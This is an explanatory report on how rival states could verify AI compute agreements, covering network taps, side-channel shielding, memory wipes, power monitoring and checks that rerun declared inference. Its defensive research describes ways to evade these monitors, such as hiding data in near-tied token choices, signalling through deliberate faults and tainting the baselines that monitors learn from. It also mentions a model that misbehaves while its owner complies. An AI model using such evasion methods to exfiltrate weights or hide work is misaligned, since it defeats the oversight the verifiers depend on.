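Encryption may also become harder to handle. Nvidia is moving towards trusted execution environments that encrypt the traffic between its chips and hide the keys even from the data centre's operator. The prover might then be unable to decrypt its own records for an evaluation. The two sides would have to either agree to leave the monitored links unencrypted or find another way to read the traffic.

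### When the two sides' devices disagree

If the prover recomputes a hash and its result differs from the one the verifier's processor produced, the processor may be leaking data. But the prover's copy of the traffic may also be incomplete, or a chip may have made a random error.

Cankaya's draft distinguishes three kinds of failure during an evaluation. If the prover can't produce data that match a hash, it has failed the check. If a rerun gives a different answer, the prover may have lied about the work, or there may be a technical fault. If the two sides' computers produce different verdicts, the facility releases no result. The last two lead to an investigation, but the draft doesn't specify how to investigate because that is partly a political question.

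Even a blocked result can leak information. A malicious device could cause an error to signal "yes" and work normally to signal "no", sending one bit each time. Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree in advance on a maximum number of faults and investigate any device that exceeds it.

They would also have to decide what happens to customers' traffic in the meantime. If traffic stops at every mismatch, the verifier can shut down the site by making its own processor fail. Cankaya estimates that 256 accelerators can earn about $100,000 a day, so a site with 200,000 could lose nearly $80 million a day. If traffic continues, the prover could cause faults so that some periods have no reliable records. A spare gateway from a different supplier might reduce the problem, but the rivals would still need a rule for when both gateways fail.

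### Objections and replies

Readers of Cankaya's draft raised several objections in the published comments. One reader argued that exact reruns would require every program and library on the site to behave identically each time. Operators would have to freeze all their software or retest it after every update, and this burden would drive both honest and forbidden work to unmonitored chips.

Cankaya replied that inference software usually gives identical results under fixed conditions, and that DeepSeek's V4 model already runs on fully repeatable code. Repeatability also makes training more stable, which gives AI companies their own reason to want it. The critic accepted the reply for inference but not for training, where each step depends on the ones before it. Elsewhere in the discussion, Cankaya suggested that an agreement could start by verifying inference and rely on audits of finished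 models until methods for verifying training are ready.

The same critic considered false alarms the more serious problem. The evaluation software will sometimes flag innocent work, so a cheater could stay within the normal range of errors and wait for the verifier to start ignoring the alarms. Another reader made a similar point about using AI agents to look for forbidden uses. Cankaya's draft calls for tests to identify common false alarms, but no procedure yet separates them reliably from cheating. False alarms would be less of a problem for rules with clear answers, such as a list of approved models, than for a ban on certain uses.

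Another commenter asked about an AI model that misbehaves while its owner is trying to comply. Such a model could act through permitted channels, so its traffic would pass every hash check, and the threat of punishment might not deter it. The gateway would still keep a record of what the model sent out, but somebody would have to recognise the misbehaviour in it.

Another reader asked whether the design would rule out training a model across several data centres, since the links between them carry enormous amounts of data and are hard to guard. Cankaya called this a tricky case, but expects future sites to be large enough to make such training unnecessary. If a company insisted on it, the verifier could randomly sample the data on those links.

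One commenter pointed out that hidden data centres would defeat the design, so both sides would at least need to trust the same method of tracking chips. Cankaya agreed that this problem is important and has to be solved first, but expects the solutions to be more political than technical.

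## What stops hidden work or messages that bypass the monitored wires?

A prover could bypass a perfect network tap in two ways. It could send results out by a path the tap doesn't cover, such as radio or the power cables. It could also run secret work on idle chips and keep the results in the building until it found a way to remove them. Shielding and inspections address the first problem, while memory wipes and power measurements address the second.

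### Containing side channels

Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) proposes equipment that a verifier could add to an existing site. The design draws a boundary around each unit of eight racks, or 576 Nvidia accelerators, and defends every physical path across it.

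| Path | Defence |
|---|---|
| Radio | A sheet-metal enclosure, metal sheets between racks, a jammer and a receiver |
| Power cables | Filters that block high frequencies, plus added electrical noise |
| Optical fibre | Re-emission at the boundary, or inspection of the optical parts |
| Sound through air, floors and racks | Metal panels, gaps between racks and vibration-damping supports |
| Cooling pipes and water | Electrical grounding, and a tank in which the water falls through air |

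The fall breaks up the column of water, which could otherwise carry sound or electrical signals along the pipe. A plate of tempered glass under each rack would shatter if someone drilled up through the floor.

The plan relies on the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which limits how fast any signal can carry data:

*C* = *B* × log₂(1 + *S*/*N*),

where *C* is the maximum number of bits per second, *B* is the range of frequencies available in hertz, *S* is the power of the signal and *N* is the power of the noise. Enclosures and filters reduce *S*, and jammers increase *N*. To hold a radio channel 1 gigahertz wide to 1,000 bits per second, the noise must be about 1.4 million times as strong as the signal. Some existing enclosures, built to a US National Security Agency specification, weaken radio signals by a factor of ten billion. An enclosure for AI racks would do worse, because air, water, power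 and fibre all have to cross its walls.

Power cables are harder to secure. A filter has to let the supply current through, and commercial models also pass other frequencies up to roughly 10 kilohertz. If the signal and the noise are equally strong, each cable can carry 10,000 bits per second, and the 64 cables of one unit can carry 640,000. MIRI expects that added noise could cut each cable's rate to tens of bits per second.

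Noise from a jammer could also drown out the signals that the verifier's own receiver is meant to detect. One remedy is to switch the jammer off briefly, without warning, and listen. Another is to give the receiver a copy of the noise to subtract. Engineers have subtracted noise this way with ordinary radios, reducing it by a factor of about 8,000.

Unannounced inspections are meant to find what the sensors miss. Inspectors could look for antennas, sound emitters or fibres that have no legitimate purpose, X-ray some parts, and take a few racks apart. Dismantling ten racks could put about $40 million of hardware at risk, so inspectors might prefer to cut open cheaper components that make good hiding places.

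MIRI also suggests keeping the sensors' full sensitivity secret, so that a cheater can't know what is safe to try. This conflicts with Cankaya's own later draft, in which both sides check that the sensors behave as specified.

### Why the target is kilobits and not zero

Some leakage is very hard to stop. For example, low-frequency magnetic fields can pass through metal walls, although in experiments they have carried only about 5 to 100 bits per second. MIRI therefore accepts a leak of a few kilobits per second, which makes the defences much cheaper.

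At 5 kilobits per second, a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take

70 billion × 8 ÷ 5,000 = 112 million seconds,

or about three and a half years. A text of 1,000 characters would take 1.6 seconds.

However, leaks from several units add up. A site with 100,000 accelerators would have about 174 of the eight-rack units. If all of them leaked at 5 kilobits per second, the same model could leave in about a week. Hiding 174 channels from the sensors and inspectors would be very risky for the prover, but negotiators should probably still set a limit for the whole site as well as for each unit. The facility that evaluates secret records needs a much stricter limit, because even a few bits could matter there.

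MIRI estimates that the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 per unit, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks. This estimate excludes guards and inspections. The price of power filters is especially uncertain because manufacturers mostly build them by hand to order. MIRI judged the whole plan feasible based on a three-week research sprint, without a prototype.

### Filling the memory to empty it

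Shielding does not stop a prover from training a forbidden model inside a sealed unit and storing it there for months. Wiping the unit's memory would destroy the model, but the verifier needs proof that the prover has really done it. A *memory challenge* provides this proof by leaving no room for anything else:

1. The prover fills all the memory with unpredictable data that it can't compress.
2. The verifier asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations.
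3. The verifier times each reply. The deadline is too short for the prover to recalculate missing data or fetch them from another machine.

If the prover secretly keeps 1% of the memory for itself, 300 random questions have a 95% chance of exposing it.

According to Cankaya, a server can read its own memory in about 70 to 200 nanoseconds, while reading another server's memory takes about 1,000 to 2,000. On a well-tuned connection, random delays should be small enough for the verifier to detect the difference. But Cankaya knows of no one who has used timing over a network to tell one server's memory from another's.

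In *Memory Wipes*, samdorey reports that Amodo has begun testing memory wipes. Sending enough data over a 400-gigabit link to fill a 500-terabyte rack would take two to three hours, so the team had each machine calculate the data to fill its memory from a short starting number. Each value is a hash that depends on earlier ones, so a cheater who deleted a value would have to repeat many hashes to recover it.

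The test server's main processor could calculate 40,900 hashes in a millisecond, the longest reply time the team assumed. The team designed the data so that recovering a value would take at least 65,536 hashes. A processor about 60% faster would remove that margin.

The team's one-millisecond figure is a cautious estimate of network delay, but it is hundreds of times longer than a fetch from another server takes, so a deadline that long could not detect borrowed memory. The verifier would have to set a much shorter deadline, disconnect the machines, or wipe all of them at once.

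The team first demonstrated wiping on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, where it erased more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of memory and an attached disk. From later tests on H200 accelerators, it estimated that wiping one compute tray of Nvidia's GB200 system would take 43 minutes, excluding the disks. The team had corrected this figure because the first published results left out part of the security requirement.

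Disks are much slower to fill. A one-terabyte drive with an advertised speed of 4,000 megabytes per second averaged only about 160 when the team filled it. At that speed, filling 15 terabytes of disk could take more than 24 hours. A weekly wipe that included the disks would use at least 14% of the machines' time, compared with about 0.4% without them.

Samdorey expects less than one gibibyte (about 1.07 gigabytes) to remain unwiped, because the machine needs some software to run the test. A 70-gigabyte model would fill the unwiped space of at least 66 such machines, but a short text would fit easily in one. The team still needs a way to wipe network switches, which have their own memory.

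### Adding up the work

The verifier can also check whether the chips had any capacity left for secret work. Cankaya and colleagues argue that if enough sampled records prove correct, the verifier can be more confident that the declared work left too little time and computing power for anything else. FlexHEG would test this by accounting for compute with signed receipts, but Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do the accounting with sensors outside the chips.

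The first is to compare the hours that the chips were active with the hours that efficient software would need for the declared work. This can make an honest prover with inefficient software look guilty. If the verifier assumes that the software reaches 50% of the chips' peak speed but it reaches only 40%, a fifth of the active hours will seem unexplained.

Inspectors could estimate the number of operations from the power draw and check whether the pattern of power use fits the declared work. Sensors could also record temperature or electromagnetic emissions. Whatever the method, inspectors would have to look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators. They could also check whether the cooling equipment and heat output match the meter readings.

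A simplified example shows how measurement error can hide some work. Suppose a site has 100,000 accelerators, and the declared work keeps 90,000 of them busy. Each busy accelerator draws 1 kilowatt, including its share of the server, and each idle one draws 0.3. The expected total is

90,000 × 1 + 10,000 × 0.3 = 93,000 kilowatts.

If the meter and the prediction together could be wrong by 2%, the verifier has to tolerate an extra 1,860 kilowatts. Starting secret work on an idle accelerator adds 0.7 kilowatts, so about 2,660 accelerators, only 2.7% of the site's accelerators, could do secret work without raising an alarm. If they were H100s running at 40% of their peak speed, they could perform about 3 × 10^25 operations in a year. A former US executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, about three times as many.

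The example also assumes that the prover can't affect the error. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much a prover could affect it on Nvidia A100 accelerators. The energy for one 16-bit operation ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mostly depending on the numbers in the calculation. The verifier has to accept anything up to the top of that range. If the declared work uses less, the prover can use the remaining energy for hidden work.

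Energy and time both limit the hidden work. If the declared work uses a fraction *h* of the chip's capacity, the measurements give these limits:

- energy: 2.14*h* + 0.26
- time: 2 × (1 − *h*)

Both limits are in units of the chip's full capacity for 16-bit work. The 2 in the second limit allows for hidden work in 8-bit arithmetic, which can run twice as fast. The smaller limit applies, and the worst case for the verifier is at *h* = 42%, where both equal about 1.16. So even with a perfect power meter, the verifier can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's 16-bit capacity. This bound is pessimistic because the prover might not be able to exploit every uncertainty at once. In tests, runs that hid work using up to 41% of the chip's capacity used the same total energy as honest runs.

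Kimpson and colleagues calculate that rerunning the declared work on the verifier's own hardware could reduce the bound from 1.16 to 0.34, but the verifier would also have to know the chip's clock speed, and no method of observing it is ready for use. The bound falls to 0.059 if the verifier also knows more about the chip's idle power and the hidden work resembles two language-model calculations that the team measured. A prover might choose hidden work that does not resemble them. The measurements came from the chips' own energy counters, and extending the bound to a whole data centre remains an open problem.

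### Recognising the pattern of declared work

A sensor that records rapid changes in power use can reveal more than one that measures only the total. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current sensor to the power supply of one H200. Software learned the patterns of three declared activities: reading prompts, generating answers and idling. It flagged anything else, so it needed no examples of forbidden work.

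In a test on a separate day, the software detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, with a median delay of three seconds. It gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours, but the chip was busy for only about half an hour of that time, so the false alarm rate on a busy chip is uncertain. Even at one false alarm every 8.8 hours, 100,000 sensors would produce more than 11,000 an hour.

The method depends on honest recordings of the declared work. If the prover secretly trains a model while the verifier is making these recordings, the software may treat training as normal. In one experiment, the hardest case went completely undetected when training made up about 5% of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold. The software gave no extra false alarms, so the verifier would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

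Kimpson recommends that the verifier witness the recordings, spread them over several sessions, and regularly test the monitor with known forbidden work that closely resembles the declared work. The experiment used a small model on a single chip, and the evasion attempts were not designed to fool this detector. An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which may have an innocent explanation.

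*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) applies a similar approach to a whole facility's power meter, using modelled workloads. It looks for a regular rhythm in the power draw that training produces and inference lacks. The method can't detect training if something filters out that rhythm.

### Data centres that nobody declared

None of these methods can find an undeclared data centre, because the verifier can install enclosures and sensors, or wipe memory, only at sites it knows about.

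Electricity records could help find hidden chips. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, considers a site with 16 H100 chips, the largest cluster that a treaty drafted by MIRI would leave unregistered. With cooling, it would draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households. If it had its own meter, its steady use day and night would stand out. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, only six had such a steady load. Utilities have already found hidden loads of this size. BC Hydro, a utility in British Columbia, used measurements from its local lines to help cut cannabis growers' electricity theft by more than 80%.

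This method would not directly detect a site behind the meter of a larger business, so inspectors would have to visit possible hosts. In many of Parshall's scenarios, this would take roughly as many visits as US workplace-safety inspectors make now, about 30,000 a year.

A single large cluster could be hidden in fewer places. Training a model with 10^27 operations in two years would take about 20,000 H100s and 32 megawatts, and only around fifty industrial sites in the United States use enough power to conceal that load. But about half of those sites generate their own power, and Parshall leaves off-grid power for later work.

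Baker and colleagues also propose tracking chips from the factory until their destruction, checking the locations and owners of random samples. This could reveal a hidden site regardless of its power source, but the verifier would first have to locate the chips already sold.

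## How can secret records be checked without revealing them?

A hash commits the prover to a record, but someone still has to open some of the records and check them without showing the verifier their contents. Nuclear arms control has a precedent for this called an information barrier, an instrument that gives only a pass-or-fail result. Kütt and Glaser built one around a 1970s processor.

### Two instruments for inspecting warheads

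*Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, 2001) describes one of the best-documented barriers, built by Sandia National Laboratories. TRIS compares an object's gamma rays with a template, a stored measurement of a known item. Two small computers sit in a welded steel container with a steel plate between them. The "red" computer handles the secret measurement, and the "black" one runs a keypad and a four-line display. They communicate by light through pinholes in the plate. Once a measurement begins, only whole numbers that stand for fixed messages may cross. If the red computer sends the number for "confirmed", the black one looks up that message and displays it.

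The red computer sorts the gamma rays into 17 energy groups, subtracts the background radiation and compares the result with the template. The object's score is roughly the average squared difference, in units of the expected error. A perfect match would score about 1, and the object passes if it scores below 4.

The red computer also signs each template, so nobody can replace it later. It calculates the signing key from two random numbers, one from each side, so neither side can work out the key alone. The key disappears when the power goes off.

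Brookhaven National Laboratory developed an earlier barrier, CIVET, in the early 1990s. *Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements* (Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues, 2001) describes a device with one main circuit board, no operating system and no memory except four removable cards. The first card contains the program. The inspector supplies the second, which has a check code for every word of the program, and the board stops if a word doesn't match its code. The third contains the host's secret template, and the fourth is working memory. US agencies tried CIVET on warheads and their components in exercises, according to *Building a dedicated information barrier system for warhead and sensitive item verification* (Zuhoski, Indusi and Vanier, 1999).

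### One instrument, two kinds of trust

Arms-control specialists distinguish *certification*, which gives the host confidence that its secrets are safe, from *authentication*, which gives the inspector confidence that the result is true (Marleau, *Authentication Issues in Zero Knowledge Protocols*, 2015).

Each side would have an easier task if it supplied the instrument. Seager and colleagues prioritize protecting the warhead's secrets, so the host supplies TRIS. This makes authentication harder than it was under earlier missile treaties, when inspectors brought their own radiation detectors.

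TRIS gives the inspector two ways to check the host's equipment. A scanner examines the steel container for holes in about ten minutes, and identifies it by the random crystal pattern in its welds. The inspector can also type in a number, which both computers combine with their software before hashing it. The hashes must match those from an identical machine with software known to be correct. This second check would detect altered software on unaltered hardware, but altered hardware might produce the right hash and then run different software.

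Russian specialists who studied CIVET's design looked for ways either side could cheat. An inspector might hide a transmitter in the instrument, or a memory chip disguised as an ordinary component, while a host might swap the object or irradiate the detector through a wall. The proposed remedies include measuring the background radiation and checking for voltage when the power is off, which would reveal a hidden battery.

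AI records have an advantage over warheads because their hashes tie them to the traffic that the tap captured, whereas a hash can't show that a sealed canister contains the right warhead. But checking AI records may require rerunning a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, while a TRIS template has only 17 numbers. Even the simpler warhead check is still being developed. *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* (Hamel, Hammon and colleagues, 2024) describes a new version with the same red and black halves.

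### Comparing objects without recording the secret

Physicists have also tried to avoid recording the secret at all. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues used non-electronic neutron detectors to confirm that two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition (*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, 2016).

In schemes of this kind, the host preloads each detector with counts so that a genuine warhead will bring them all to the same total. Suppose a genuine warhead would add 300 counts to one detector and 450 to another. The host loads the first with 700 and the second with 550, so both end at 1,000. The inspector sees the same total on every detector and learns nothing about the design, while a fake produces uneven totals. To keep the host from loading the detectors to suit a fake, the inspector randomly chooses which set of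 preloaded detectors to use on a reference warhead and which to use on the object under test.

Sandia objects in *Overcoming the Trust Barrier in Nuclear Weapons Verification Measurements* (R&D World) that the inspector gives up control of the measurement and so has trouble trusting the result. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) showed that another physical method, sensitive to both an object's isotopes and its geometry, is feasible. These methods don't transfer directly to digital records, but cryptographers have a mathematical counterpart, the zero-knowledge proof.

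### A sealed facility for AI records

For AI, Cankaya's draft proposes an *evaluation environment* with at least three small computer clusters, each isolated from outside networks. The prover trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. They use hardware and software from different sources. A check would work like this:

1. The verifier picks hashes at random and sends them in through a one-way link.
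2. The prover supplies the original data and the details needed to repeat the work. Optical splitters give every cluster the same input.
3. Each cluster hashes the data and compares the result with the earlier commitment.
4. Each cluster reassembles the network packets into prompts and answers, reruns the model, and checks the work against the agreed rules.
5. The clusters compare their verdicts. If they agree, the result leaves through a link that both sides can observe. Otherwise nothing leaves.

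A single hash can cover parts of two answers, so the prover can help the verifier choose complete records by publishing labels such as "these 500 hashes cover one customer's answer". The verifier doesn't have to trust the labels, because the facility checks them against the records' contents.

To get a false "pass" from the facility, an attacker would have to make all three clusters give the same wrong answer. That is hard if the clusters have little in common, but a bug in a shared software library could affect all three. Aircraft and railways already use redundant computers that compare results, though mainly to survive accidental faults.

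The facility needs much tighter protection against leaks than the AI racks do, because the verifier's own computers read weights and customer data inside it. The equipment might fit in three racks, which would make it practical to guard closely. A shared facility would be easier to guard than one in every data centre, but the secrets would have to leave the site. Harack and colleagues discuss a shared data centre in a neutral location that both sides have verified. Baker and colleagues list small clusters that rivals can secure together as infrastructure that still has to be built.

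### Borrowing speed from a computer that nobody trusts

A computer simple enough to trust is probably too slow to run a large model, so Cankaya proposes using it to supervise a fast one. The simple computer sends the fast one the model and the recorded input, but withholds the output that the prover claimed. The fast computer returns its own result, and the simple one compares it with the claimed output.

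Suppose the prover claims that a calculation gave 7.31. A malicious accelerator that received this number with the question could return it without doing any work, so the verifier would send only the question. The easiest way to produce 7.31 is then to run the calculation. An accelerator with a hidden copy of the prover's answers could still look them up, so the verifier would want to repeat some checks on hardware from another supplier.

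The part of the hardware that must be trusted can be very small. Cankaya points to TrustGuard, a research design in which a simple checker repeats an untrusted processor's arithmetic before any output leaves. The prototype checker took 3,543 lines of hardware description code.

### Why a rerun gives slightly different numbers

The comparison is harder because a rerun can give a different result. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00, each small number is lost in the rounding, and the total is 1.00. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01.

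An accelerator splits each sum among many circuits, and the split can depend on the chip, the software and the *batch size* (the number of requests it processes together). A tiny difference in the result can change the next token when two candidates are almost tied, which may then change the rest of the answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt on a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model gave 80 different answers, even though the model was always supposed to choose the most likely token.

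Two techniques keep the differences small. First, the verifier feeds the recorded answer back into the model, so a mismatch at one token doesn't affect later ones. This is typically three to five times as fast as generating the answer again, because the model can process all the tokens in parallel. Second, the prover records the *seed*, the starting number for its random choices. Many systems add a random number to each candidate token's score and pick the token with the highest total. With the same seed, the rerun uses the same random numbers, so only rounding should cause a mismatch.

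### Accepting small differences

Some methods allow a margin of error. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a check that requires stored data to match their hashes exactly but accepts recomputed numbers within a tolerance.

Karvonen and colleagues measure how far each recorded token scores below the rerun's top choice, and average this over many tokens. They tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters on Nvidia A100 and H200 chips. More than 98% of tokens matched in honest reruns. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the method needed at most a few thousand tokens to detect almost perfectly when a model's weights had been compressed to 4 bits. It had trouble with subtler changes to the 30-billion-parameter model when the honest runs came from a mix of chips. For example, it couldn't reliably detect a small increase in the randomness of the model's token choices.

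A prover could also hide data in its choices between nearly tied tokens. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that its check would limit hidden data to less than 0.5% of the output of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. In the paper's example, the time needed to steal a one-terabyte model rises from about one day to more than 200. The paper gives the false-alarm rate as 1% in one place and 0.01% in another.

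Even a low false-alarm rate becomes a problem when the monitor runs for years. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, report that the 2025 rule, applied as an alarm on the first "dangerous" token, went off on nearly every honest stream of 250 answers. Their own monitor keeps a running score that starts at 1. Suppose 20% of honest answers contain a suspicious mismatch. The monitor could multiply the score by 1.8 after each such answer and by 0.8 after any other. Honest traffic doesn't raise the score on average, because

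0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.

If hidden messages raise the share of suspicious answers to 50%, the score typically reaches 200 after about 29 answers. Honest traffic has at most a 0.5% chance of ever reaching that score. After allowing for errors in measuring how often honest answers look suspicious, the lifetime risk of a false alarm is at most 1%.

The monitor took a median of 6 to 14 answers to catch senders who didn't know the seed. A sender who knows the seed can hide data only where an honest mismatch is plausible. The table shows the highest rate of hidden data the researchers tested for this kind of sender.

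| Model | Tokens that differ in honest reruns | Answers with at least one difference | Hidden bits per token | Leaks caught within 250 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 41% | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 79% | 0.047 | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 75% | 0.030 | 0% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 87% | 0.046 | 1.7% |

A prover under an AI agreement would know its own seeds, so it would resemble the more capable sender. At 0.03 bits per token, a site producing 200 million tokens per second could send 6 megabits per second, enough to export a one-terabyte model in about 15 days. Checking more samples might expose such a leak, but only if the leak caused more suspicious mismatches than the monitor allows for honest traffic. The verifier would also have to measure the rate of mismatches in honest traffic on the prover's hardware, without letting the prover inflate it.

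### Making reruns exact

If repeated runs matched exactly, the prover could not hide data in rounding differences. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) argues that most of the apparent randomness comes from missing information. In tests with unmodified software on Nvidia chips, repeated runs matched in every bit as long as the chip model, weights, software versions, division of work among chips and batch size stayed the same. Separate chips of the same model also gave identical results. Only the batch size changes during normal operation, so the prover would have to record one extra number each time the model runs.

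The exception was software that lets many circuits add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Cankaya found this in some code for models whose weights are stored as whole numbers. Kimi-K2-Thinking was the only model tested that gave different results for this reason and had no reported fix. An agreement could require the prover to avoid such code.

The verifier doesn't need the same chips either. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding in four Nvidia chips: the A100, L40, L40S and H100. For one type of block in the small Qwen3-4B model, the program matched every intermediate value on all four chips. For the more complex attention block, it matched all 71 million values at a length of 4,000 tokens.

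Rerunning 3,200 requests a day for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token would take about three high-end processors, based on the raw arithmetic. Imitating the rounding would probably raise this to at least 30. That is still a small number for a large data centre, but much longer requests or larger samples could require thousands.

Exact reruns might also reveal secret work. If the prover slips an undeclared request into a batch, the larger batch can change the rounding of the declared answers. But some batch sizes gave identical results, and above about 4,000 tokens the batch size stopped affecting how the model processed a prompt. The rounding also didn't depend on the contents of the other requests, so it could reveal that there was an extra request but not what was in it.

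Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical checks to remain necessary where companies use many kinds of hardware and software. But rivals could write the record-keeping into their agreement, which would make exact reruns more realistic. Still, Cankaya's program covers only Nvidia chips and finished models, not training. It also doesn't yet imitate *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token through only some of their parts. Most leading models now work this way.

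### Measuring what a rerun can't explain

A system can use both statistical and exact reruns if the verifier measures how much information in the output remains unexplained. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (2026) proposes sending all of the prover's traffic through a device that commits to it in encrypted form. The verifier then picks an output at random, and the prover must show that a permitted calculation on the recorded inputs predicts it well.

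Information theory provides a natural measure. If the permitted calculation gives a token probability *p*, the token contains

−log₂ *p*

bits of unexplained information. A token that the rerun predicts with 99% probability contributes about 0.014 bits, while one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 contributes about 10. An exact rerun leaves nothing unexplained. A limit on the total would restrict what the prover could send out from secret work, even if the verifier never discovered what that work was.

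The proposal describes three ways to keep the rerun confidential: the prover repeats the work inside an enclosure the verifier controls, the verifier repeats it inside one the prover controls, or the prover supplies a zero-knowledge proof. It also outlines a plan for a prototype. The declared work could be harmful even if the total were low, so the verifier would still need to check the model and its uses.

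### Proof without a shared facility

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that secret data satisfy a stated condition without revealing anything else about them. The prover could show that an approved model gives the recorded answer when run on the data that produced a given hash. The verifier would check the proof on its own computer, and none of its hardware would need access to the prover's secrets.

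The cost has been the main obstacle. In 2024, the zkLLM system took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. A verifier who wants 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of records are false needs about 3,000 checks, which would take

3,000 × 803 seconds ≈ 28 days

on one GPU. Karvonen and colleagues also report 986 seconds for generating a cryptographic commitment. If the prover had to repeat this for every check, the total would rise to about 62 days.

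Karvonen and colleagues cite a more recent figure that is no lower, about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model with a general-purpose system from 2025. It isn't directly comparable with zkLLM's result, because zkLLM's pass covered 2,048 tokens at once.

Proving only a sample of requests would reduce the computing needed. At zkLLM's speed, 28 GPUs could produce 3,000 proofs a day. Cankaya estimates in a draft that proofs for a model 100 times as large would take about ten times as long, if the trend in zkLLM's tests continued. The same number of proofs would then need about 280 GPUs, or 0.14% of a site with 200,000. Longer requests would need more computing, and nobody has confirmed the trend at that size.

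These proofs also work with whole numbers, whereas AI chips round fractions. A proof that ignores the rounding may not match the chip's output exactly, so the checker would again have to tolerate small differences, which a cheater could exploit. Imitating the rounding inside a proof is still an open problem. The usual proof systems also reveal the model's architecture, which a company may want to keep secret.

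Proofs may require less computation if the verifier accepts a weaker guarantee. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes comparing a small sample of the values inside a model, which should expose a server that used a substantially different model. This could help enforce a rule that only approved models may be used, but it might miss a prover who ran the right model and hid data in a few tokens.

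### What a verdict gives away

Even a perfect facility reveals some information to the verifier each time it releases a result. A pass-or-fail result can carry up to one bit. If a check can also end without a result because the clusters disagreed, the three outcomes can carry up to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits.

A hostile verifier could use those bits to learn other secrets. Suppose its software secretly returns "fail" whenever the prover's model has more than 512 layers. Depending on the result, the next check could use a threshold of 256 or 768, and ten checks would identify any number of layers from 1 to 1,024. Both sides should therefore approve the software before it runs. This is harder when the verifier's tests must stay secret, since the prover can't be sure what they measure.

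Because all clusters must agree, the verifier's cluster can't send a false "fail" on its own. But it can still signal through deliberate faults, and Cankaya's draft gives no number for the agreed fault budget.

The budget has to be smaller than it might seem, because the choice of *which* checks fail also carries information. If a device may cause up to *k* faults in *n* checks, it can send at most

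log₂ [C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *k*)] bits,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* checks out of *n*. Three faults in 1,000 checks can carry about 27 bits, and 19 are enough for a 128-bit encryption key.

Honest parties would sometimes exceed a very small fault budget. If each check has a 0.1% chance of an accidental fault, a facility that runs 1,000 checks a day would exceed a daily limit of three faults on about 2% of days, or roughly seven times a year. A malicious device that used all three permitted faults every day could leak about 10,000 bits a year, so the two sides would need a yearly limit as well as a daily one.

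The facility could also release results less often. One combined verdict for 1,000 checks can carry at most 1.6 bits, however many individual checks fail, if the facility always releases it at a fixed time. The verifier would wait longer for a result, and after a "fail" it would need further checks to find the record responsible.

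## What would installation, repair, alarms and cost demand?

All these designs assume that somebody installed the equipment correctly and that nobody has altered it since. Cankaya calls for a plan that secures every stage of a device's life but has not written one, and leaves open how to install and power the network taps. Each side's fears at each stage suggest one plausible procedure.

### From the factory to the shredder

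The hash processor in the Secure Gateway Device serves the verifier but sits in the prover's building and reads the prover's traffic, so both sides have reason to worry about it at every stage.

| Stage | Who should be present | What the verifier could suspect | What the prover could suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | The verifier's staff | Sabotage by one of its own suppliers | A hidden radio or memory chip |
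| Transport | Escorts from both sides | A swap on the way | An extra part added on the way |
| Installation | Both sides | A fibre that bypasses the device | Inspectors who spy or leave something behind |
| Power supply | Both sides, for any change to the wiring | Deliberate power cuts | Messages hidden in the device's power use |
| Updates | Reviewers from both sides | A version that ignores some records | A version that leaks secrets |
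| Repair | Both sides | A fake fault that gives access to the device | An engineer who copies data |
| Disposal | Both sides | Theft of a working key | Customer data left in memory |

The verifier would make the processor itself, since Cankaya wants each side to rely only on chips from its own country. A network card that the German company Infodas makes for classified networks is a partial precedent, though it only has to satisfy allies. Staff at a secure facility configure the card's FPGA after the chip maker has finished with it. According to Cankaya, the card is approved for German, EU and NATO material up to the "secret" level.

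To reassure the prover, the verifier could deliver spare units and let the prover pick some to X-ray and dismantle, as in the sampling scheme for shared chips. The dismantled units should not contain keys that will be used.

For transport, MIRI suggests setting the electronics in transparent resin full of reflective particles. The verifier records the particles' pattern at the factory and checks it on arrival. A match shows that nobody has opened the resin since the pattern was recorded, but it can't reveal sabotage at the factory.

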